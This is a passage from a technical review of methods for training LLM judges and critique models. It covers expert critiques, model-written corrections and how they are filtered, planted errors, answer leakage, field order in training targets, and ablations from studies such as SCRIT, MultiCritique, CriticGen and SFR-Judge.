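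### Experts' critiques against experts' votes

In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, a Microsoft study from November 2026, Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal tested whether experts' written critiques help a model further improve the answer those experts voted best. They recruited 411 finance professionals to evaluate answers to 520 questions about listed companies. Each expert saw answers from three chatbots side by side, voted for the best, and wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it.

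A language model then revised the answers in two ways. In the critique condition, it received a summary of the experts' comments, with instructions to keep what they had praised and make the changes they had suggested. In the vote condition, it was told only which answer had won, not what to improve. For the final test, the researchers chose the 50 questions with the clearest winners. Another 100 professionals rated each winning answer and its two revisions from 1 to 10, without knowing which was which.

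| | Original winner | Revised with critiques | Revised with votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 6.87 | 7.33 | 7.29 |
| Questions on which it had the highest mean rating | 18 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

Both revisions beat the original by a statistically significant margin, but the 0.04 difference between them could easily be due to chance. The critique version came first on more than twice as many questions as the vote version. But with about ten ratings per question, many of those rankings must have been close, and raters were essentially split on 28 of the 50 questions.

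Every answer in the final test of the vote condition had already won its vote, so the condition tests votes less than its name suggests. For winning answers, the model's instructions were to add material from its own knowledge of the field and keep what had made the experts choose the answer. The model could look at the losing answers for clues, but otherwise this is close to direct refinement. The study therefore mostly compares revision with and without critiques, and finds almost no difference on average.

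The critiques were also short, with comments on what to improve averaging 12 words. Nearly a third of these comments were blank or had at most five words, whereas the requested length in HelpSteer3 was 50 to 250 words. Longer critiques might have had more effect. Revisions with critiques more often added tables and summaries, which the experts had asked for, while revisions with votes were better at removing irrelevant material. In one case, the model given votes cut an answer from 1,643 words to 478, although its instructions were to stay within 20% of the original length. The version revised with critiques kept much of the digression.

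Revision helped weak answers most. The lowest-rated originals gained up to 4 points, while those rated 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average. This fits the earlier arithmetic for repaired and spoiled answers, but part of the pattern probably comes from noise in the ratings. An original that happened to get generous raters counts as strong, so its revisions look worse by comparison. Rating the originals a second time would show how large this effect is.

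Ling and colleagues did not train a judge on any of this material, so their results concern using critiques to revise answers, not to judge them. Their strongest argument for collecting critiques is that it saves experts time. They estimate that an expert needs two to four hours to write a reference answer but less than five minutes to criticise an answer, which is a good reason to let a model do the rewriting.

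## Corrections written by models and how they are checked

HelpSteer3 used a large paid workforce to edit answers. A language model can write hundreds of thousands of corrections without one, but many will be wrong, so most of the effort goes into checking them.

### From raw answers to training records

*Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024) describes an early version of the process for mathematics: collecting flawed solutions, having a model critique them, and filtering the results. Later projects also balance right and wrong answers and remove duplicates.

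The answers need to vary in quality, or the judge learns to handle only one kind. In *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had eleven models answer each question and chose a weak, a middling and a strong answer. In most cases, a judge trained on critiques of all three kinds did better than one trained on a single kind. Which models the answers come from seems to matter much less. When Tang and colleagues limited their training set to solutions by one of seven models, their judge's scores changed by at most a point.

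A model that writes critiques without help tends to approve wrong answers. If those approvals aren't filtered out, they become training targets, and the new judge learns to make the same mistakes.

If right answers dominate the training set, the judge can do well by approving nearly everything. Tang and colleagues' judge became 2.1 points worse at locating errors when three quarters of the solutions were right instead of half, and 0.8 points better when three quarters were wrong. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed every faulty chain of reasoning from a medical training set, and the resulting judge approved every step. The kinds of error need balancing too. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a set of 20,000 errors made from templates, in which the researchers cut back the most common kinds so that they would not dominate.

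Duplicates are easy to overlook because the same question often appears with several different answers. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the judge may reproduce the correction from training, and its test score will be too high. Zheng and colleagues compared the questions after standardizing their wording and found nine that were in both sets.

### SCRIT: critiques written with a reference solution

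Tang and colleagues call their method SCRIT, for self-evolving critic, because the model writes its own training data. They started with 452,000 mathematics problems. The model Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved them to produce an answer key, and the researchers kept the answers that a reward model scored highly. In a human check of 100 problems, about 85% of these answers were right, so some solutions marked wrong in the data are probably right.

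Seven models then wrote one solution to each problem. The researchers kept only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution, which left 665,000 solutions, half of them right. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve, received each solution together with a different solution that had the right answer. It first analysed this reference solution for main concepts, crucial steps and likely pitfalls. Then it wrote the step-by-step critique, verdict and correction described earlier, ending the critique at the first error.

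The reference is meant to stop the model from approving wrong solutions. Two solutions may use different methods, but they usually depend on the same concepts, so a model that has just analyzed those concepts is more likely to detect where a solution misuses them.

Next comes the check. The same model receives the problem *p* and the correction *t*, without the reference, and judges *t* like any other solution. The researchers keep the record only if

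*g*(*p*, *t*) = (1, −1),

where *g* is the model's verdict, 1 means that the solution is right and −1 means that it has no faulty step. The formula doesn't involve the answer key. The check therefore depends on the model's unaided judgment, which is the weakness that the reference was meant to fix.

About 51% of the records passed. The rate was 91.8% for grade-school problems and 27.1% for olympiad problems, so the filter skews the data toward easy problems. This may not be a drawback, since in a separate test, starting training with easier problems raised the judge's score for locating errors by 2.1 points. After balancing, 170,000 records remained. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the critique, verdict and correction, and left the reference out of the input so that the judge would learn to work without one.

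| Test | Before training | After training | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers after correcting wrong solutions | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| The same, with half the solutions right | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| The same, with the untrained model's own solutions | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |
| Locating the first error (F1) | 37.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |

The F1 score combines accuracy on right and wrong solutions. An error counts as located only if the judge flags a step within one of the human label and its correction reaches the right answer. The researchers added the second condition because a judge can flag the right step for the wrong reason. In one case, a judge correctly flagged step 2 of a handshake problem but misunderstood the error and gave 22 as the corrected answer instead of 12.

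Most of the improvement is on wrong solutions. The trained judge scored 62.1% on the balanced set, still below the 64.0% that the original model scored on the same benchmark by solving the problems from scratch, without the solutions.

Tang and colleagues also trained the model on critiques of the same solutions written without a reference, which shows roughly how much the extra training contributes. That version's average over the first three tests rose from 53.0% to about 55.1%, while SCRIT reached 58.3%. Its score for locating errors rose only from 37.8 to 38.7, while SCRIT reached 45.1. Extra training therefore explains at most part of the gain, and most of the rest comes from better records. But those records contain both a critique and a correction, and no ablation removes the correction, so we can't tell which of the two matters.

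The check contributed less. With 10,000 training records, removing it lowered the average share of correct answers from 56.8% to 56.0%, about as much as changing the model that wrote the solutions did. The drop in F1 score, from 40.2 to 37.2, is more convincing.

### What a working correction proves

There are two common ways to check a correction. A program can compare the correction's final answer with the answer key, or a model can read every step, as in SCRIT. *Critic-CoT* (2024) uses the answer key. If a critique finds an error and the refined answer is right, the researchers keep the critique and refinement. If the refined answer is still wrong, they sample a new critique and refinement, because either the revision failed or the critique missed an earlier mistake.

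The table shows the results of both checks on four invented records for the bakery answer, which gave 12 × 15 as 170 and the number of rolls left as 40. We assume that the model reading the steps makes no mistakes.

| Critique | Correction | Final answer matches | Every step valid | Critique is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 is 180, not 170. | 12 × 15 = 180. 180 − 130 = 50. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
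| 12 × 15 is 180, not 170. | 12 × 15 = 180. 180 − 130 = 60. | No | No | Yes |
| Both steps are fine, but the result should be 50. | 12 × 15 = 170. 170 − 130 = 50. | Yes | No | No |
| You can't multiply trays by rolls. Add 15 twelve times. | 15 added 12 times is 180. 180 − 130 = 50. | Yes | Yes | No |

Losing the second record matters little because, although its critique was good, there are plenty of others. The critique that approves both steps and then rejects the result is typical of those written with a reference answer. The model was given the correct answer, 50, and rejects the 40 without finding the cause of the error. Tang and colleagues found many such critiques and introduced their check to remove them, which matching final answers would not do.

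The critique about trays and rolls passes both checks. It contains a made-up rule of arithmetic and advice to the student to abandon a good method. But the correction it leads to has no errors, so no check that looks only at the correction can reject the critique.

Repeating the revision gives a more reliable measure of a critique, but easy problems can distort it. *MMC* (2025), a project on models that reason about images, keeps a critique if at least 3 of 10 revisions made with it are right. If the reviser ignores a useless critique and fixes the answer on its own 10% of the time, the critique still passes with a probability of 7%. That probability rises to 32% if the reviser succeeds on its own 20% of the time, and to 83% if it succeeds 40% of the time. A fairer rule would require revisions made with the critique to be right more often than revisions made without one.

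Another option is to judge the critique as well. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) requires both a correct revision and a critique that is relevant and useful as guidance, because a revision can be correct even when the critique was vague and had nothing to do with the improvement. This would probably remove the record about trays and rolls, but it requires grading critiques, a difficulty that using corrections was supposed to avoid.

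### Several critics instead of one

Reference solutions help when problems have definite answers. For other questions, Lan and colleagues developed MultiCritique, which combines several models' critiques to try to reduce errors. GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B and InternLM2-20B each critiqued the same 32,100 answers, which covered 123 kinds of task. For each flaw, a critique gave the location, a description, a suggested revision, the criterion involved and the severity.

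GPT-4 then read all four lists and sorted each point into one of seven quality categories, most of which describe a kind of flaw. It merged the good points into one critique and rewrote or dropped the rest. The critics never saw each other's work, because in early trials models that did influenced one another and wrote less varied critiques. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also left out reference answers for mathematics and code, because these made the critiques too alike. SCRIT may have less of this problem, since it draws its references at random from several models' solutions.

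To test the merging, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the merged critiques and on each teacher's critiques alone.

| Source of the training critiques | Correlation with human scores | Critique quality (1–10) | Revisions that were right (maths and code) | Revision quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged from four models | 59.7 | 5.17 | 20.9% | 6.05 |
| GPT-4 | 58.5 | 5.07 | 18.4% | 5.87 |
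| Claude-1-instant | 56.8 | 5.01 | 19.0% | 5.79 |
| Qwen-1.5-72B | 57.3 | 4.89 | 17.7% | 5.81 |
| InternLM2-20B | 54.7 | 4.84 | 17.5% | 5.82 |

The merged critiques came first in every column, but the lead over GPT-4 alone is small for a method that needs four critics and two more rounds of work by GPT-4. It is unclear whether the variety of critics or the vetting produced the gain, because the critiques from single teachers were not vetted. GPT-4 might have done as well by checking several of its own critiques.

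MultiCritique's records contain suggestions but no corrected answers. It used corrections only to check a second data set, which pairs a better critique with a worse one for reinforcement learning. Four small models each used each critique to revise the answer eight times, and a reward model scored the revisions. MultiCritique kept a pair only if revisions based on the supposedly better critique scored higher on average.

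This check, which filters pairs by revisions, made a large difference to the judge's critiques. Their quality score was 5.71 before reinforcement learning and rose to 6.07 with checked pairs, but fell to 4.84 with unchecked ones. The check hardly affected the judge's correlation with human scores (63.3 against 63.1).

The method also needs teachers better than the student. In preliminary tests, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gained little from the data, probably because it already outscored GPT-4 on both of the researchers' benchmarks.

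### Planting errors in good answers

Developers can also work in reverse by starting with the correct bakery answer, changing 180 to 170, and using the original as the correction. They don't have to find the error because they already know its location and type. This works only if the original is correct, because the judge learns to overlook any other error in it.

OpenAI used planted errors to train CriticGPT, a model that criticises code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs from being too easy to find, contractors were supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked three model-written critiques along with their own explanation,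 and these rankings were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. CriticGPT learned to write only critiques, so the original code was never used as a correction for it to imitate.

The planted bugs mainly helped the contractors who ranked the critiques. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but agreed more when they knew of a specific bug that a good critique should mention. In automated grading by GPT-4, critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, even on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself.

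Models now plant most of the errors, and many of their attempts fail. *FormalRx* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to plant errors in 17,000 mathematical statements written in a formal language. Of 70,000 candidates, 56,000 compiled, and 52,521 of those also passed a second model's check of the error label. Automatic checks can miss changes that didn't introduce an error. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), researchers planted errors in scientific papers and inspected 40 of those that had passed a program's checks. They judged 33 to be real errors, 5 to be ambiguous, and 2 not to be errors.

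For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng and colleagues defined 14 types of clinical error, such as removing a safety check, inventing a test result or reversing cause and effect. Three models inserted these errors into medical reasoning, and 86 physicians reviewed 14,982 candidates. Two physicians independently checked a sample of 1,000 candidates, with a known change to look for. They agreed on 84.7% of the steps (a kappa of 0.69 after allowing for chance agreement).

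The researchers accepted a physician's changes to a record only if at least two of three models supported them, and dropped 1,600 candidates that failed. This probably removed some physicians' mistakes, but it could also have removed cases where the physician was right and the models were wrong, which would be the most useful for training.

They then trained Qwen3-8B to label each step right or wrong, with and without the physicians' review:

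| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps found | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| Error-free chains with a false alarm | 2.1% | 5.6% |
| Overall score | 86.5 | 84.8 |

The best of 20 untrained judges, GPT-5.4, had an overall score of 75.4. The trained model had an advantage because the same process produced its training and test errors. It was weaker at detecting omissions, which are harder to spot because there is no false statement to find. It found 97.5% of steps with an altered number, but only 53.4% of those affected by a missing prerequisite and 68.8% of those affected by a missing safety check.

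The training data included the original, correct chains, but only as further examples to label. This judge never wrote a critique or a correction, so its results show that good planted errors and careful labels are useful, but don't show whether correction data is.

### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the bugs people caught in ChatGPT's ordinary output. CriticGPT also learned not to mention several types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A judge trained this way can therefore become worse at detecting common natural errors while its score on planted errors improves.

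In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles. One fifth of the solutions contained planted errors, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the original, correct step. The researchers then gave the models partial solutions that ended in an error, either planted or made by a model trained on error-free solutions.

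On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, gemma-3 recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of planted ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the mistake a quarter of the time.

When the researchers compared natural and planted errors in multiplication, at least 95% of the natural errors they sampled also appeared, digit for digit, among 10,000 planted ones. The planted errors were therefore not simply of the wrong kind. But natural errors occur where the model finds the wrong step plausible, while planted errors occur at random places, where the model would usually have got the step right and can easily spot the error.

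This explanation applies most directly to a model that checks its own work. A judge that reads another model's answers may not share that model's blind spots, and the gap between planted and natural errors can be much smaller. *World Models in Words* (2026) reports that a model trained with DPO to choose between valid and invalid physical reasoning was right 79% of the time on planted errors and 71% on natural ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the model kept most of its advantage over chance on natural errors.

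Tang and colleagues compared SCRIT directly with training on planted errors, in which the model inserts an error into a correct solution and then writes a critique and correction. After training on 170,000 of these records, the average share of right answers after correction was 49.0%, compared with 53.0% for the untrained model. Most of the planted errors were simple arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables, so the judge had little practice correcting subtle ones. When Wu and colleagues asked models to plant errors, the models often wrote implausible ones or stated that the step was wrong.

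The evidence from *MedPRMBench* is more encouraging. Zheng and colleagues tested their medical judge on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions written by models, in which people labelled the naturally occurring errors. Training raised the judge's F1 score from 10.8 to 55.3, although it included no labelled steps in mathematics. Some of that gain may come from learning how to label steps at all. A version based on Llama also reached only 25.2. Still, the result suggests that training on varied planted errors, checked by experts, can teach a judge something that carries over to natural ones.

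### Critiques that give the answer away

A critique of the bakery answer could just say "The answer should be 12 × 15 − 130 = 50," which a reviser only has to copy. This is called answer leakage. Filtering critiques by the corrections they lead to makes it worse, because a critique that contains the solution nearly always leads to a correct revision. Under the rule in *MMC*, such a critique would probably score 10 out of 10, while an accurate diagnosis that left some work to the reviser might score 6.

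A judge trained on leaked answers learns to solve the problem and state the result. When it can't solve the problem, it will give the reviser a wrong answer and no diagnosis to check. This does the most harm when a separate model does the revising. In SCRIT, the judge has to write the solution anyway, so the main risk is that the critique before it becomes uninformative.

Some developers try to prevent leakage when the critique is written. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) prompts the teacher model to guide the student "without directly providing the full answer". The prompt also calls for the correct approach, so the teacher has to decide how much to reveal.

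Checking afterward is also difficult. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* tests whether a critique is relevant and useful for revision, and a leaked solution could pass on both counts. Tang and colleagues wrote a stricter test for the *RealCritic* benchmark, in which a model reads the whole output and rejects it if the critic solved the problem before criticising the answer, or named an error and then substituted its own solution instead of fixing the error.

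A program could also reject any critique that contains the final answer. That would catch the one-sentence critique above, but it would also reject good critiques of errors in the last step. For example, if a student writes 180 − 130 = 60, a good critique would naturally say that the result should be 50.

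## Supervised training on verdicts, critiques and corrections

Once a record has passed its checks, developers join the input *x* and the target into one sequence of text, with a label before each field of the target so that a program can separate the fields later. They usually compute the loss only on the target, because the judge doesn't need to learn to write questions or flawed answers.

Suppose the target contains a score *s*, a reason *r*, a suggestion *u* and a corrected answer *a′*, in that order. Its log-probability is then a sum with one term per field:

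log *p*(*s*, *r*, *u*, *a′* | *x*) = log *p*(*s* | *x*) + log *p*(*r* | *x*, *s*) + log *p*(*u* | *x*, *s*, *r*) + log *p*(*a′* | *x*, *s*, *r*, *u*).

Training minimizes the negative of this sum, usually as an average over tokens.

A language model writes from left to right, so each field can depend only on the fields before it. When this judge grades the bakery answer, it writes the score before it has written 180. A user who needs only the score could stop the judge at that point and get the same number. Corrections can influence the score only through training, because learning to write them changes the weights that also produce the score.

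If the correction comes before the score, the score's term becomes log *p*(*s* | *x*, *r*, *u*, *a′*), and the judge can compare the flawed answer with the correction. Whether this helps depends on whether the correction is right. It usually is in training, where it comes from the record, but in use the judge has to write it. If the judge also calculates 12 × 15 as 170, the flawed answer will appear correct.

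Critiques carry the same risk. A wrong critique can anchor the verdict that follows it, which may explain why verdict-first judging worked best for training in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. The advantage was largest for the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which fits this explanation. Verdict-first judging was also the most accurate format in five of eight settings, and in seven of the eight its critiques supported the verdict more often than critiques written first did. That agreement is weak evidence of better critiques, since a critique written afterward can simply defend the verdict, right or wrong. These judges weren't trained on either order, and training might change the results.

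The order of fields in the target probably also affects how much a judge learns from the verdict. When the verdict follows a critique that explains why the total is wrong, the verdict "wrong" is almost certain, so its term in the loss is close to zero and the judge learns little from it. If the verdict comes first, the judge has to predict it from the question and answer alone.

### CriticGen and its missing ablation

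CriticGen uses the four fields above, with the score first. Du and colleagues took questions from five mathematics and general reasoning datasets and had models of various sizes answer them. GPT-5 wrote several scoring criteria for each answer, covering clarity, correctness and consistency of reasoning, then filled in the four fields for each criterion. If the answers to a question didn't cover the full range of scores from 0 to 5, GPT-5 also wrote answers to fit the missing scores.

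Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then evaluated the same answers independently. The researchers kept a record only if both models gave the same score as GPT-5. After they also removed near-duplicates, 1,180,929 records remained for training and 23,619 for testing.

The agreement filter makes the scores more reliable, but it discards answers on which good judges disagree, which are probably the hardest to score. It also compares only scores. If all three models gave the bakery answer a 2 and GPT-5's rewrite said that 60 rolls were left, the record would stay in the training set.

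Du and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on the complete targets. They made three passes over the data and used no reinforcement learning. The largest model's scores correlated at 0.956 with the reference scores, up from 0.834 before training. For the ablation, the researchers trained the smallest model on targets with some fields removed. They again used GPT-5 to judge which rewrites were improvements.

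| Fields in the target | Correlation with reference scores | Answers improved |
|---|---|---|
| Score, reason, suggestion, rewrite | 0.941 | 73.5% |
| Score, suggestion, rewrite | 0.932 | 60.5% |
| Score, reason, rewrite | 0.930 | 61.6% |
| Rewrite only | No score | 62.4% |

Removing part of the critique hardly changes the score but makes the rewrites much worse. This is expected from the field order. The model writes the reason and the suggestion after the score, so they can affect the score only by changing the weights during training. But the model can read them when it later writes the rewrite.

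The small drop in correlation may still be a real effect. The judge's scores leave 11.5% of the variance in the reference scores unexplained with all four fields, 13.1% without reasons and 13.4% without suggestions. The test set is large enough that the choice of test records probably doesn't explain the difference, but two training runs on identical data might differ by as much.

The results for rewriting are harder to explain. Removing the reason lowers performance by 13 points and removing the suggestion lowers it by 12, but the rewrite-only model, which trained on neither, did slightly better than both of those models. Perhaps the reason and the suggestion help only together, because the reason locates the flaw and the suggestion specifies the edit. The rewrite-only model may also have benefited from spending all of its training on rewriting. A model that never trained on suggestions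 also doesn't write them when it revises, so the ablation can't separate the effect of training on suggestions from the effect of writing one before each rewrite.

No variant removes the rewrite while keeping the score, the reason and the suggestion, so the effect of the 1.18 million corrections on the scores is unknown.

Another limitation is that the reference scores come from the teacher, GPT-5. A high correlation means that the judge has learned to score as GPT-5 does on the kinds of answers and criteria it was trained on. GPT-5 reached only 0.921 on the test records, even though the reference scores were its own, but the judge's higher correlation doesn't make it better than GPT-5 at judging. It may have learned to reproduce the scores on which GPT-5 and the two other models agree, without the variation in any single GPT-5 reading.

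Almost all of the improvement in scoring disappears on unfamiliar data. Training raised the Qwen2.5-7B version's scoring result from 0.636 to 0.952 on CriticGen's own test, but only from 0.752 to 0.756 on Feedback Bench, a set of answers and criteria from another project. Rewriting improved only a little even on CriticGen's test, where the model improved 69.5% of the answers before training and 73.2% after. An untrained 14-billion-parameter model from Mistral improved 73.8%.

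### Reconstructing an answer from its evaluation

The SFR-Judge models trained on a task that resembles correction, and here the researchers did test what happens without it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, describe how they trained these judges at Salesforce on 680,000 pairs of a better and a worse output. There are three kinds of pair:

- **Critique pairs (70%).** Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct evaluates the same input 20 times. An evaluation with the right verdict is the better output, and one with a wrong verdict is the worse.
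- **Verdict pairs (15%).** These are critique pairs without the critiques.
- **Response deduction (15%).** The judge receives the question and a correct evaluation, and has to write the answer that was evaluated. The original answer is the better output, and an attempt by the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the worse.

For the bakery record, response deduction would give the judge the critique that 12 × 15 is 180, not 170, and that the subtraction starts from a wrong total. The judge would have to reconstruct the flawed answer, "12 × 15 = 170. 170 − 130 = 40." Like correction, this exercise connects a criticism with the exact text it concerns, but it gives the judge no practice at correcting errors.

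Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote all the rejected answers in this exercise, so a judge could learn to avoid that model's style without paying much attention to the evaluation.

The loss combines imitation with direct preference optimization. If *y*₊ is the better output, *y*₋ the worse, *p* the judge and *p*₀ the same model before training, then

*L* = −log *p*(*y*₊ | *x*) / (|*y*₊| + |*x*|) − log σ(β log [*p*(*y*₊ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*₊ | *x*)] − β log [*p*(*y*₋ | *x*) / *p*₀(*y*₋ | *x*)]).

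The bars around *y*₊ and *x* stand for length in tokens, and β controls how close the judge stays to the original model. The first term is ordinary supervised training on the better output, which keeps that output's probability from falling. The second term is the usual DPO loss.

Wang and colleagues trained several versions of their 8-billion-parameter judge and averaged the results over seven benchmarks for choosing between two answers, two for classification (such as whether a document supports a claim) and four for ratings.

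| Version | Choices between two answers | Classification | Correlation of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 71.3% | 82.4% | 0.55 |
| Imitation only | 73.2% | 82.8% | 0.66 |
| Without verdict pairs | 76.3% | 84.3% | 0.68 |
| Without response deduction | 80.3% | 84.8% | 0.70 |
| Full training | 80.9% | 85.4% | 0.68 |

Response deduction made little difference. It added 0.6 points in both choices and classification, but ratings were slightly better without it. The gains may come from extra training, since response deduction supplies 15% of the pairs.

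Verdict pairs make up the same share of the data, and leaving them out lowered performance on choices by 4.6 points, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain their benefit. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that long targets dilute the verdict, as described earlier. Field order may also contribute, because SFR-Judge writes its critique first, and by then the verdict is nearly certain. The verdict pairs helped even though the judges in this test wrote critiques before their verdicts.

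Imitation alone gained only 1.9 points in choices. This suggests that a judge benefits from seeing bad evaluations as well as good ones, and a record with one verdict, one critique and one correction doesn't include any bad ones. (The finished judges were also less biased than the untrained models, but the ablation doesn't report bias separately.)

Wang and colleagues also had the 70-billion-parameter judge rewrite poor answers according to its own critiques, then trained a smaller model to prefer the rewritten answers to the originals. That model won 44.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, against 43.6% when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, without the judge training, rewrote the answers. They attribute the judge's ability to refine answers to response deduction. But the 0.7-point difference reflects the judge's entire training, and they did not repeat the test with a judge trained without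 response deduction.

### What critiques add without a correction

Training on critiques may improve a judge's weights, and writing a critique before the verdict gives the judge a chance to reason about the answer. Experiments often don't separate these two effects.

After filtering the critiques that their FARE judges had written, Xu and colleagues removed the critique from a fixed share of the samples and changed those samples' instructions to ask only for a verdict. They tried shares from 30% to 70%. The smaller judge's average accuracy at choosing between two answers stayed between 61.1% and 62.7%. Its F1 score for locating faulty steps ranged from 52.1 to 58.0, with no clear trend. The larger judge's overall average varied by less than two points. Within this range, the share doesn't seem to matter much. They didn't train a version only on verdicts or only on full critiques, so the experiment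 doesn't show what each contributes.

Both teams also tested whether their trained judges need to write a critique. The scores below come from different benchmarks, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Judge and task | With critique | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge-8B, choices between two answers | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| SFR-Judge-8B, correlation of ratings | 0.68 | 0.58 |
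| FARE-8B, choices between two answers | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| FARE-8B, locating faulty steps (F1) | 63.5 | 63.7 |
| FARE-20B, choices between two answers | 72.6% | 72.1% |
| FARE-20B, locating faulty steps (F1) | 84.4 | 73.3 |

Critiques hardly help, or even hurt, when the judge compares two answers, but they help considerably when it rates a single answer. The two FARE judges differ sharply on finding faulty steps, but the result for FARE-20B does not isolate the effect of critiques. Its base model normally reasons in hidden text before it replies, and the verdict-only test removed this reasoning along with the critique. The 11-point loss may come mostly from the missing reasoning.

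These judges were all trained on critiques, so good results in the verdict-only column don't mean that critiques are useless as training data. To test that, researchers would have to remove critiques from the training set.

In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot answers that people had rated without recording their reasons. A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, evaluated each text 16 times, and the researchers kept the first evaluation whose rating matched the human one. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write out the reasoning from these evaluations, followed by the rating. For comparison, they trained the same model on the ratings alone.

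The main measure is Kendall's tau, which compares how the judge and people order every pair of texts. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relationship. The table shows four of the eight tasks and the average of all eight.

| Task | Untrained | Trained on ratings | Trained on reasoning and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of stories | 0.177 | 0.329 | 0.463 |
| How engaging stories are | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.048 |
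| Student essays | 0.202 | 0.283 | 0.322 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.176 | 0.072 | 0.264 |
| Average of eight tasks | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.281 |

Training on ratings alone did not improve the judge on average, but adding the reasoning helped on most tasks and gave an average tau of 0.281. Ignoring ties, this means the judge put 64% of pairs in the same order as people did, up from 60% for the untrained model. The judge got much worse at ranking stories by how engaging they are, which the researchers suspect was due to a lack of good data. Training on reasoning from a different model, gpt-oss-120b, gave almost the same average tau (0.280).

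The benefit is more striking because the filter is lenient. On a five-point scale, a model choosing ratings at random would have a 97% chance of matching the human rating at least once in 16 attempts. Some of the reasoning in the training set must therefore have reached the right rating by luck.

The gap between the two trained versions probably overstates how much the model learned from the reasoning. The base model normally reasons before it answers, and training on bare ratings taught it to stop. Comparing the version trained with reasoning to the untrained model is fairer in this respect, since both reason before they rate, and the gain is nearly as large. The version with reasoning also trained on each task separately, while the ratings-only version apparently trained on all the tasks together, and the researchers did not match the number of training tokens.

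Zhang and colleagues also tried explanations that a model wrote after seeing the human rating. They used these explanations to write clearer rating instructions for larger models, not to train judges. Agreement with people rose from 0.303 to 0.330 on the first task, from 0.354 to 0.376 on the second and from 0.166 to 0.172 on the third. Reasoning written before the rating gave 0.380, 0.370 and 0.188, which is better on the first and third tasks and slightly worse on the second. The gains suggest that explanations written after seeing the verdict can be useful, which is encouraging for data sets whose critiques come from a teacher that already knows the answer.

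### A comparison that would isolate the correction

None of these experiments removes corrections from a judge's training data while keeping everything else the same. The closest is *Generative Verifiers* (2024), which trained judges to label solutions right or wrong. Adding correct solutions for the judges to imitate improved their verdicts on every task, although adding too many made the verdicts worse. Judges that gave the verdict directly, without any written reasoning, also improved. For them, the benefit must have come from changes to their weights, as it would for a judge that writes its correction after the score.

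Solutions and corrections are different, though. A correct solution to the bakery problem could start by working out how many full trays the 130 sold rolls amount to. It would teach the judge how to solve such problems but not what was wrong with 12 × 15 = 170. A correction that keeps the original method shows both. To tell these effects apart, researchers could train five versions of a judge on the same flawed and correct answers:

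| Text after the verdict | What a comparison with the row above would measure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | – |
| Critique | The critique, together with its extra training |
| Critique and a correct solution to another question | More training on correct solutions in general |
| Critique and an independent solution to the same question | Knowing how to solve this question |
| Critique and a correction of the answer | Seeing the error replaced in its original place |

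The added solutions and corrections should be about equally long. The verdict should also have the same weight in the loss of every version, because longer targets would otherwise dilute it. Researchers could ensure this by averaging the loss separately over the verdict and the remaining text, then adding the two averages in a fixed proportion.

For answers that are already right, the correction would be an unchanged copy. Without such records, the judge could not learn when to approve an answer. But they also reward copying, which caused trouble for the HelpSteer3 edit model, so results for right and wrong answers should be reported separately.

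If every version gives its verdict first, the judge could stop there during the test, and any difference in accuracy would come from training. A second set of five versions that give the verdict last would show whether writing the correction also helps the judge decide. All the versions should also write critiques for the same separate reviser, because verdict accuracy could miss an effect on the critiques. In *RefCritic*, imitation alone produced accurate verdicts but advice of little use.

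The test labels should come from an answer key or from people, because a judge can match its teacher's scores without becoming more accurate. Tang and colleagues' mathematics records would be a good starting point, since they already include critiques, corrections and an answer key, though the key is imperfect.

The experiment would need several training runs per version and a large test set. If corrections helped only as much as response deduction did, the difference would be 0.6 points. If exactly one of two judges were right on 10% of the test answers, it would take about 11,000 answers for that difference to reach twice its standard error, not including the variation between training runs.

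## Rewarding a judge when its advice leads to a right answer

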